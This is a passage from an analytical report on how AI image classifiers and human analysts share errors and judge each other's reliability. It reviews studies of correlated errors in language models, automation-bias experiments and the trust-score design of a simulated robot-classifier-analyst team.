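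Dawid and Skene's method still requires members' errors to be independent once the true label is fixed. A team of three cannot test this when there are two possible labels, and Egami and Shin (2026) explain why in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Three members can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (two error rates per member and the share of positive cases), so it will generally fit whether or not the errors are independent. Four members give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six for checking the fit, although a good fit still doesn't prove independence.

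### Common-cause errors

Common-cause errors are mistakes that two team members share because they rely on the same faulty input or assumption. In the running example, the classifier and analyst use the same photograph, and mud on the lens can make both misidentify the object in the road. Their agreement is then evidence about the photograph more than about the object.

Suppose a classifier and an analyst are each right on 90% of images. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of images and are both wrong in 1.2% of those agreements. Now suppose they both always fail on the same 5% of images, their other errors are independent, and each is still right 90% of the time overall. They are then both wrong in 5.8% of agreements, nearly five times as often.

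Meanwhile, their agreement rate rises to 90.5%, so the team looks better. If a third member of the same kind has the same blind spot, all three pairwise rates are 90.5%. The three-member calculation then gives each member an accuracy of 95% and implies that only about 0.3% of a pair's agreements are wrong, so the blind spot can't be detected from the agreement rates.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two sources of joint error. For members with error rates e1 and e2 and a correlation ρ between their errors,

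joint error rate = e1e2 + ρ√(e1(1 − e1)e2(1 − e2)).

In the example with a shared blind spot, ρ is 0.47. The joint error rate cannot exceed the better member's own error rate. If one member is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the weaker member shares all of the better member's errors.

A team can remove some of this dependence by recording its causes. For example, if fog makes everyone less accurate, the team can compare answers separately for clear and foggy images. Egami and Shin extend this to any recorded feature, including image quality or an annotator's fatigue. They tested their method on 1,412 online complaints in China, using labels from three AI models to estimate how alleging official wrongdoing affected whether a complaint was reported upwards. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained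 the answer based on expert labels in 86% of resamples, compared with 15% to 57% when they treated a single model's labels as correct. The shortfall from 95% may well come from causes nobody recorded. Egami and Shin recommend collecting some expert labels when independence is in serious doubt.

### An analyst who sees the AI's label first

The simplest common cause is the classifier's label. Suppose the analyst sees it before answering, copies it half the time, and judges independently otherwise. With the illustrative accuracies of 60% for the classifier and 84% for the analyst, copying raises the agreement rate from 57% to 78% but lowers the chance that an agreed label is right from 89% to 70%. If the analyst always copies, that chance falls to 60%, the same as for the classifier alone.

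Conflict remains just as informative in this example, because the analyst contradicts the label only after judging independently. The classifier is still right in 22% of conflicts. A command centre that doesn't know whether the analyst saw the label first should therefore discount agreement much more than conflict. Egami and Shin recommend not showing human annotators the other labels. The example doesn't show how often people follow an AI's answer.

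### How often AI models share errors

A second classifier doesn't copy the first one's answer, but both may have learned the same mistakes. The best recent measurements of shared mistakes come from language models answering text questions, so they show how large the problem can be, but not how large it is for classifiers of military images.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. More accurate classifiers may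 therefore share a larger proportion of their errors.

Kim and colleagues also treated one model's answers as correct and scored the other models against them. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because mistakes they shared with the scoring model counted as correct, and it made stronger models look worse. A team that grades its old classifier against a newer one should expect the same distortions.

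Many models can be worth surprisingly few independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracies would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

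Dawid and Skene's method did not fix this. It labeled 70.7% of the sentence pairs correctly, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%. The method treats frequent agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it gives extra weight to models that share mistakes.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items people disagreed on. But the panel was worth only about two votes on a separate test with clearer answers. The legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the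 vote.

Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Running one model repeatedly does not solve the problem either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 265,000 answers, 50 per case, and warns that a model can repeat an answer because of a bias or a memorised shortcut.

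Human opinions appear to be more independent than those of AI models. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth four to six independent votes on the same kinds of sentences. This is a reason to check a classifier with an analyst rather than another AI model, even if the analyst is less accurate, but only if the analyst works from different information or at least judges without seeing the classifier's label.

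Teams can also detect some shared errors without ground truth by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must have made the same mistake. On three data sets, Gorbett and colleagues found that 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check could certify errors in 2% to 11% of them. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that answers alone cannot reveal those cases without further assumptions.

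### When a surprising report lowers trust in its source

An analyst can also compare a label with what they already believe. If launchers almost never appear on a road, a "launcher" label is evidence both that a launcher is there and that the classifier has made a mistake.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann formalised this in 2003. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one guesses, saying "launcher" with probability g whatever is there. Let b be the analyst's prior belief that there is a launcher and r the prior probability that the source is reliable. After a "launcher" report,

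new trust = br / (br + g(1 − r))

new belief in a launcher = b(r + g(1 − r)) / (br + g(1 − r)).

A "launcher" report lowers trust in the classifier whenever b, the prior probability of a launcher, is smaller than g, the probability that a guessing classifier says "launcher". With b = 0.02, r = 0.80 and g = 0.50, one report cuts trust from 80% to 14% and raises belief in a launcher from 2% to 16%.

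If an independent source with the same starting trust also reports a launcher, belief rises to 62% and trust in the original source recovers to 55%. A third independent report raises belief to 94% and trust to 83%, so the original source ends up more trusted than before its surprising report. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for this model, including an initial loss of trust in a source that reported something unlikely.

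The model also raises trust when a single source repeats itself, which is a weakness. Ten "launcher" reports in a row about one object would raise trust to 99%, because a guesser would rarely say the same thing ten times. But a classifier that mistakes a tractor for a launcher may do so in every frame of a video, so ten labels from the same video should count as little more than one.

In Erik Olsson's model, a source can be right any share of the time, so trust in the source can follow the same Beta distribution as before. Suppose the earlier analyst, with α = 8 and β = 2, believes there is a 2% chance of a launcher. After a "launcher" report, that belief rises to about 8% and mean trust falls from 0.80 to 0.73, almost as far as it would after a confirmed error. Trust falls this far because the analyst used their own belief in place of ground truth and so counted the report as 92% of a failure.

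This is rational when the 2% is accurate and based on good evidence. When launchers are that rare, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of object will be wrong in 92% of its "launcher" labels. Its many correct "no launcher" labels offset these errors, so over many objects the analyst's trust will stay near 80%, which matches the classifier's accuracy.

If the same classifier is moved to a depot where half the objects are launchers, the analyst may still believe that only 2% are. The classifier labels half the objects "launcher", and the analyst counts nearly all of those labels as failures. The analyst's trust drifts down towards 50%, the same as a coin toss, although the classifier is still right 80% of the time. By then a "launcher" label barely changes the analyst's mind, so the labels can no longer correct the mistaken 2% estimate.

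The sudden rise in "launcher" labels should make the analyst question the 2% figure as well as the classifier. The analyst cannot tell from the labels alone which is wrong, because a broken classifier that guessed at random would also apply the "launcher" label half the time. To find out, someone has to look under a few tarpaulins or consult a source with different weaknesses.

Once a report has changed both an analyst's belief and their trust in the source, the two are linked. If the analyst treats them as separate when the next report arrives, some evidence gets too much or too little weight, and the order of the reports affects the conclusion when it should not. The analyst can avoid this by reconsidering all the reports together, which requires remembering them. In simulations with ten reports from one source and no useful prior knowledge, agents that revised their trust one report at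 a time judged the facts about as well as agents that never revised it.

Two careful analysts can also disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that this can happen when people simply start with different trust in their sources, even if their prior views about the hypothesis don't influence how they weigh the evidence. Suppose a classifier reports a launcher, a local informant says there is none, and both analysts start out 50% sure there is one. One thinks the classifier is right 80% of the time and the informant 60%, and ends up 73% sure of a launcher. The other reverses those figures and ends up 27% sure. If each then lowers their trust in the source that contradicted their conclusion, the next pair of conflicting reports will increase their disagreement.

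## How people respond when an AI agrees or conflicts with them

Someone who judges an AI by how often it agrees with them will overrate an AI that shares their mistakes and underrate one that corrects them. In experiments, people judge AI this way when nobody tells them how accurate it is. The effect is moderate and largely disappears from their behaviour once they have an accuracy figure.

In most of the experiments, researchers count how often people change their initial answer after seeing the AI's. This measures reliance but not trust, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that an image shows no launcher and believes the classifier is right 80% of the time. The classifier labels the image "launcher". If their errors are independent, the chance of a launcher is 73%, so the analyst should switch to the classifier's answer. The analyst should also trust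 the classifier slightly less, because this label has a 73% chance of being right and they expected 80%.

### Agreement when nobody knows the AI's accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, recruited 301 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person made 30 predictions, with help from a model, about whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

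People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly agreed on the answers. The model matched the majority's answer on all 20 cases for one group, 14 for another, and 8 for the third. Everyone then judged the same ten harder cases with the same model predictions, so any difference in how much the groups relied on the model had to come from the first 20.

The model was right on 14 of the first 20 cases in every group, but which 14 differed between groups. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes as the majority. The model that agreed least was right on all six cases that most people got wrong, and wrong on six that most people got right. It was a far more useful check on people's work, yet people relied on it least. On the last ten cases, the high-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than the low-agreement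 group, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). This difference appeared whether the model was right or wrong.

In this experiment, people who had seen the model agree with them more often relied on it more. They also said they trusted it more and thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. An analyst who mistakes tractors for launchers could likewise come to trust a classifier because it makes the same mistake.

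### What changes when people learn the AI's accuracy

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin used the same 30 cases but revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20. At each accuracy level, the model agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the cases. People relied more on the more accurate model (d = 0.32 for switching). Agreement no longer had a significant overall effect on reliance.

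Agreement still affected what people thought of the more accurate model. Those who had often agreed with it rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable, and trusted it marginally more, than those who had often disagreed with it. But they did not rely on it more, and may have relied on it slightly less. Counting only changed answers would have missed the effect on people's opinions.

Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. That doubt would be reasonable. If errors are independent and the model is right 80% of the time, someone who agrees with it half the time must be right only about half the time, while someone who agrees with it 80% of the time must be right every time. In fact, the majority's answers were right on 70% of the cases in both groups, but participants could not have known that.

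The third experiment gave its 402 participants no accuracy figure and varied whether the model's agreements and disagreements with them fell on cases where they felt confident. Lu and Yin expected people to rely on the model more if it agreed with them when they felt confident and less if it disagreed, but neither effect was consistent. Disagreement on these cases lowered reliance only among people whose agreements with the model had also come mostly on cases where they felt confident. People who had agreed with the model on cases they found hard judged both the model and themselves to be less accurate.

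This is the weakest of the three experiments. The groups agreed with the model at different rates, so Lu and Yin evened out the rates by excluding 94 people who had agreed most often. Excluding people based on their responses can itself create differences between groups.

### Agreement can raise confidence without raising reliance

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, varied how often a model agreed with people on cases that people found hard. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers had built two models that were each right 66% of the time overall but gave opposite answers on the hard cases, so the software could match or contradict a participant by choosing which model's prediction to show. It matched people on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Half the participants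 learned the true outcome after each case, and everyone then judged 15 new cases without feedback.

Agreement had little effect on reliance. Among people who received no feedback, those whose answers had matched the model's five times switched to its answer about nine percentage points more often than those with one match, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Nine matches did not raise reliance further.

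People's confidence in their own predictions did rise when they got no feedback. It was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after five matches than after one, and perhaps another 0.17 points higher after nine. The researchers found no such effect when people got feedback. An analyst whose classifier keeps agreeing may therefore become surer of their own judgement without trusting the classifier more. The command centre would then receive reports that were more confident but no more accurate.

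The two sets of experiments differ in ways that may explain why agreement affected reliance in one and hardly at all in the other. Lu and Yin controlled how often the model agreed with people on cases where people felt sure of the answer, and showed only a yes-or-no prediction. Fogliato and colleagues controlled agreement on cases where people were unsure, showed the model's estimated probability, and told participants that these probabilities were well calibrated. Their participants therefore already had some reason to trust the model and less need to judge it by agreement. Their study could also have missed a small effect, because 369 of the 862 recruits failed the attention checks, leaving 493 people across 18 conditions, or about 27 in each.

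### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants compared an aircraft's features with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

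Participants began with five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After the participant answered, an adviser gave its own answer, and the participant could keep or change theirs. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. One of the nine conditions had no advice, and the first answer stood.

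The advice was right only half the time, regardless of how the researchers described the adviser. With two options to choose from, this was no better than guessing, but participants couldn't discover that because they received no feedback in the test rounds. The experiment therefore measures how much people defer to a description of an adviser. It cannot show whether they would learn from the adviser's record.

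People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice would have conflicted with about half of the first answers, so if people changed their answers only after a conflict, they did so in nearly half of conflicts. The published rates combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to how often people switched. They switched slightly more often for a human when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and slightly more often for an AI when it was described as still in testing. Describing either adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, while a harder image raised it by about four.

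Experience with AI had a larger effect, but not in a single direction. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after its advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is the least certain because only 25 participants got both questions about AI fully right.

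People who did badly in practice were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by accepting another answer. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so the 23% figure is hard to interpret as automation bias.

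The survey measured general attitudes to AI, such as whether respondents found it dangerous or exciting. Those answers can help predict who will follow an AI's advice, but they do not show whether a conflict with an AI adviser in one round lowered trust in it by the next.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

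The paper's summary tables show that cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. Its text gives rates about half as high, 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining the difference. The cadets' rate is roughly three-fifths of the public's in both sets of figures. The breakdown by type of adviser uses the lower set.

| How often people changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
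|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Easy rounds, AI wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easy rounds, AI right (rough estimate) | 11% | 10% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI adviser than to a human one.

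Cadets and the public differed most clearly in how they responded to wrong advice from the AI. In the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI.

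The paper reports that people in both groups showed "algorithm aversion", meaning they rejected a correct answer from the AI, in about 45% of rounds with correct advice. This is probably an overestimate, because the percentage seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The percentage is based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that one would expect (about 1,560, given 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

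The same counts can be used to estimate roughly how often people accepted a correction. If the AI was right in half of the easy rounds, both groups switched to its answer in about 10% of the rounds it got right. Cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct, since they scored 77% in practice and the public scored 52%, so a similar rate suggests that they accepted a larger share of the corrections. The estimate for cadets is based on only about 30 changed answers.

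Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making may explain why cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less often than the public did, but say they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used chatbots. The public came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Greater familiarity with AI does not obviously explain the gap, because neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow the AI's wrong advice.

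### Identical advice from an AI and from people

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of the source by giving people identical advice labeled as coming from either an AI or humans. In the main experiments, 436 Americans recruited online identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit post, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The researchers told everyone the advice was 80% accurate.

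People revised more of their answers about paintings (52% vs. 46%), cities (55% vs. 48%) and incomes (48% vs. 42%) when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. For sarcasm, they revised more answers when the advice was labeled human (40% vs. 34%). This matched participants' belief that AI would do better than the average person on the first three tasks and worse on sarcasm. When people revised an answer, they changed it by about the same amount for either source.

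These rates are not comparable with those from the aircraft experiments because Vodrahalli and colleagues counted any noticeable movement of a confidence slider as a revision, even if the person still favoured the same answer.

The results suggest that people have no general preference for AI or human advice, and follow whichever source they expect to be better at the task. An analyst might accept a classifier's count of trucks but prefer a colleague's opinion about where the trucks are going. The researchers asked a small group before and after the tasks which source was better, and found no systematic change in their answers. In between, these participants had seen 32 pieces of advice without learning whether any of it was right.

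### How far beliefs move after agreement and conflict

Counting how often people switch answers misses changes in confidence, such as when an analyst goes from 95% to 70% sure of the same answer. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured these changes in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

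When people were at least 90% sure and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by less than one percentage point on average. Disagreement moved confident people much more. Those who thought it very unlikely that a person was over 21 raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, and those who were nearly sure that a person was over 21 lowered theirs from 97.6% to 77.6%. People whose estimates were closer to 50% moved only about eight points when the AI disagreed.

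This is almost the opposite of what a standard calculation gives. The AI labelled 82.5% of the over-21s and 30% of the under-21s as over 21. If its errors were independent of the participant's, an "over 21" label should raise an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, and an estimate of 45% to about 69%. People adjusted their estimates too much when they were nearly certain and too little when they were unsure.

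Some of the apparent overreaction may have been justified. People's first estimates favoured the correct answer only 62% of the time, so many of those who were nearly certain were probably overconfident. Behaviour also varied widely around the averages. Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time, and 32 of them never changed one. An average move of 29 points can therefore come from a minority who changed their minds completely while the majority ignored the AI.

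The AI's advice raised people's accuracy from 62% to 66%, but the AI alone was right 76% of the time. The AI was more accurate than 91% of participants were in their final estimates, so most of them would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group. This hardly changed how they revised their estimates, which seems to conflict with Lu and Yin's second experiment. But it also hardly changed how accurate they thought the AI was. At the end, those told it was 76% accurate put its accuracy at 68% on average, and the others put it at 67%. Lu and Yin, by contrast, compared people who had seen very different figures, 50% and 80%.

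People who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight, about 3.4 points more for every ten-point difference in believed accuracy. There was little sign that a conflict made people rely on the AI less afterwards. After largely ignoring an AI that contradicted a confident belief, people seemed to adjust their judgment of the next face slightly less, but this effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other factors. Conflict changed people's judgments of a face much more clearly than their opinions of the AI.

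### One AI misleading several operators

When several operators see the same AI output, one mistake can mislead all of them. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied this with 17 people who watched a simulated drone flight through a virtual-reality headset. The scene was dark, and a marker appeared over each object, red if the AI classed it as a target and blue if not. They had 2.5 seconds to make their own decision.

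In half of the blocks, the colour appeared immediately and was right 78% of the time. In the others, it appeared roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time. Operators were right on about nine in ten objects when either version of the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50% with the fast version and 61% with the slow one.

The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams, weighting each answer by response time. Teams of eight reached the right answer 74% of the time when the fast AI was wrong, and every time when the slow AI was wrong. Baker and colleagues conclude that operators followed the fast AI before they had looked properly, so their errors coincided, while the slow AI's delay gave them time to form their own view.

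The team results are weaker evidence of shared errors than they appear, since the fast AI's teams may have done worse mainly because their members were less accurate. Even with independent errors, a majority vote among people who are each right half the time is also right only half the time, while eight people who are each right 61% of the time would reach the right answer about 73% of the time. The simulated teams in both conditions did better than these figures, so the response-time weights or differences between operators must have helped.

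The perfect score for the slow AI's teams is also based on few cases. Each version covered 150 objects, so the slow AI would have been wrong on about 15 and the fast one on about 33. Speed and accuracy changed together, so their effects can't be fully separated. But people resisted the more accurate AI more, which is the opposite of what its accuracy would lead one to expect, so timing is the likelier explanation. Some operators, though, may have answered before the slow AI's colour appeared.

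A vote among analysts can fail badly if they have all seen the same wrong label. Suppose eight analysts are each right 90% of the time when working alone, and their errors are independent. A majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 99.7% of the time. If a wrong label reduces each analyst's accuracy to 50%, the vote is also right only 50% of the time on the images the classifier got wrong. The members of Baker and colleagues' teams never talked to one another, but in a real team, one operator who noticed the mistake could warn the others.

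### Online participants and trained analysts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who took part online, and many were poor at the task. That probably makes them more willing than a trained analyst to accept a wrong answer. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft than the public and followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often. They were also the only group to respond clearly to how well tested the adviser was.

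Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion. This decision was part of the dermatologists' own work, whereas the cadets were students identifying aircraft from a guide, which is not their job. The dermatologists revised 29.7% of their answers after advice labelled as coming from an AI and 29.8% after advice labelled as human. The online participants had revised between 34% and 55%, depending on the task and the label. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to revise an answer.

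Experts sometimes resist advice they would do better to follow. The dermatologists were right about 68% of the time before seeing the advice and 74% afterwards, while the advice itself was right 83% of the time. Kovach and colleagues discuss a study of professional radiologists who also gave an AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with its help than without it. Experiments on the public may therefore exaggerate the risk that trained analysts will accept a classifier's mistakes and understate the risk that they will reject its corrections.

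Lu and Yin found that online workers judged an AI by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. It is less clear whether trained analysts do the same. Experienced analysts feel confident about more images, which could strengthen the habit, but they may also know more about where a classifier tends to fail.

None of the experiments resembles months of work with the same classifier. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. Real analysts may also have less freedom to choose. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require military staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who accepted a wrong label under such a rule would be following orders, whether or not they trusted the classifier.

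## A trust score shared along the chain from robot to classifier to analyst

People who don't know how accurate an AI is may judge it by how often it agrees with them, and a software trust score can work in much the same way. In Wan and colleagues' *DASH* simulation, every robot, classifier and analyst has a trust score that rises when the classifier and the analyst agree and falls when they disagree. The scores therefore measure agreement, which can differ greatly from reliability.

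### The simulated team

Each run of the simulation has 200 missions. In each mission, the command centre sends robots to find ten objects of one type, which can be cars, trucks, people, animals or trees. A robot that spots a likely target sends a photograph to the classifier, and neighbouring robots move in to photograph the object from other angles. If the classifier is too uncertain about the label, it requests the analyst's help. The mission succeeds if the team finds its targets within the time limit. Simulated attackers try to take over members of the team, and the command centre plants checks with known answers to detect takeovers.

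The classifier processes photographs from high-scoring robots first and may drop those at the back of the queue. A low score can therefore be hard to raise, since a robot can't earn new agreements from photographs that aren't processed. A member with a score of 0.6 also has only a 60% chance of receiving any given piece of information from a teammate.

### How the score rises and falls

The formula for each member is

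trust score = (matches + 10) / (tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t),

where "matches" is the number of the member's tasks that ended in agreement and t is time. The fraction is the Beta model's mean trust for someone who starts with α = 10 and β = 0, as if the member had already completed ten tasks without a mismatch. The exponential factor lowers the score as time passes, however well the member does.

When a member's score drops below 0.3, the command centre checks that member. If the member passes, its counts and clock return to zero, which restores its score to 1. If the member fails, the command centre reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the classifier or replaces the analyst.

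A new member whose tasks all end in mismatches falls below the 0.3 threshold after 23 tasks, when its score is 10/33 × e^(−0.023), or about 0.296. This assumes that t counts tasks, as it does in Wan and colleagues' published pseudocode. On the same assumption, the time factor alone brings a member with a perfect record below 0.3 after 1,204 tasks.

| Share of tasks that end in a match | Tasks until the score falls below 0.3 |
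|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 20% | 58 |
| 50% | 530 |
| 74% | 907 |
| 100% | 1,204 |

The trust score can take longer to reveal a member that guesses at random than one that contradicts everyone. A broken classifier that guessed among the five object types would match the analyst about 20% of the time, so the command centre would check it after about 58 tasks. If the only choices were "launcher" and "no launcher", it would match half the time, and the command centre would not check it for about 530 tasks.

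A good record delays the check further. A member who matches on 200 tasks in a row and then never matches again reaches the threshold only after another 241 tasks, about ten times as many as a newcomer takes.

The time factor also makes scores hard to interpret. A score of about 0.40 could belong to a member who has matched on all of 916 tasks, or to one who has matched on six or seven of the first 30. But the factor usefully ensures that even members who always agree eventually face a check.

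However, that depends on what t counts, and Wan and colleagues also describe t as elapsed mission time. If t rises by one per mission, the factor lowers a score by only 18% over a whole run, and a perfect member never reaches the threshold. The starting score is also unclear. The formula gives every new member a score of 1, but in the text robots start at a moderate level, such as 0.5. Replacing the fraction with (matches + 5) / (tasks + 10) would produce a starting score of 0.5, but a new robot would then need only seven straight mismatches to trigger a check.

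### Consensus and innocent members

The robot, the classifier and the analyst share the result for each photograph they handle. Suppose the robot's photographs are flawless, the classifier is correct on 90% of them and the analyst on 80%, as in the earlier example with a drone pilot. The classifier and analyst agree on 74% of the images, so after 100 tasks all three have a score of about 0.69. The scores don't show that the robot made no mistakes or that the classifier is more accurate than the analyst.

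The rule can distinguish between robots because several of them share the same classifier and analyst. A robot with mud on its lens will probably cause more conflicts than the others, so its score will fall faster. But the classifier and analyst both take part in every comparison, so their scores rise and fall together. An analyst who corrects the classifier loses as much as the classifier does, and can keep both scores as high as possible by copying its labels. A fairer rule would divide the loss according to how likely each member was to have been wrong.

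The rule also gives higher scores to members whose errors have a common cause. After 100 tasks, the two members with a shared blind spot in the earlier example would each score 0.83, compared with 0.76 for equally accurate members whose errors were independent.

When several robots see the same object, the command centre also compares their reports. Their scores rise if they agree and the classifier or the analyst confirms the result. A robot that disagrees with the others loses points, and if they all disagree, they all lose points. This comparison is useful evidence about individual robots, but the robot that disagrees may have the best view. For example, three robots might approach the tarpaulin when only the third can see tractor wheels sticking out at the back. If the other two report a launcher and the classifier agrees, the third robot loses points even though its report is correct.

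These penalties would matter less if a low score only triggered a check, because an innocent member should pass it and return to a score of 1. The check measures correctness, so the design does not depend on consensus alone. But before the check, the innocent member receives less information and, if it is a robot, waits longer in the queue. Members who make the same mistakes agree with each other, so they keep high scores and may never be checked.

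### Belief, uncertainty and the analyst's prior

The simulation combines the classifier's and analyst's opinions with subjective logic, a system for reasoning with probabilities that rest on different amounts of evidence. A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Subjective logic separates these cases by dividing an opinion into belief in each possible answer (b), uncertainty (u), which is the share not committed to any answer, and a prior probability for each answer (a), also known as its base rate. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, and

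probability of an answer = b + a × u.

Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, gives a way to calculate belief and uncertainty from evidence. If r out of n observations support an answer,

b = r / (n + 2) and u = 2 / (n + 2).

The 2 is a convention, and a larger number would mean that uncertainty fell more slowly as evidence came in.

Subjective logic also distinguishes between the two analysts in the Beta model example, who had the same mean trust of 0.80 but different parameters (α = 8, β = 2 and α = 80, β = 20). With a prior of 0.5, the first analyst's trust consists of 0.70 belief, 0.10 disbelief and 0.20 uncertainty. The second analyst's consists of 0.79 belief, 0.19 disbelief and only 0.02 uncertainty, because it is based on far more evidence.

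*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) distinguishes "vacuity", a shortage of evidence, from "vagueness", evidence that fits several answers. For example, a photograph is vague if it clearly shows a vehicle but not whether it is a car or a truck. The version of subjective logic in the simulation cannot represent vagueness separately, because the classifier must assign its belief to individual object types.

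### How far the analyst can change the answer

In the simulation, the classifier supplies b and u, and the analyst supplies a. The classifier requests the analyst's opinion only when u is above 0.25.

Take a case in which u is 0.3 and the analyst puts 0.9 on truck and 0.1 on car. If the classifier's beliefs are 0.45 for car and 0.25 for truck, the results are

car: 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

truck: 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.52.

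The analyst has changed the answer from car to truck. If the classifier's beliefs are instead 0.50 and 0.20, the results are 0.53 for car and 0.47 for truck, and the answer stays car.

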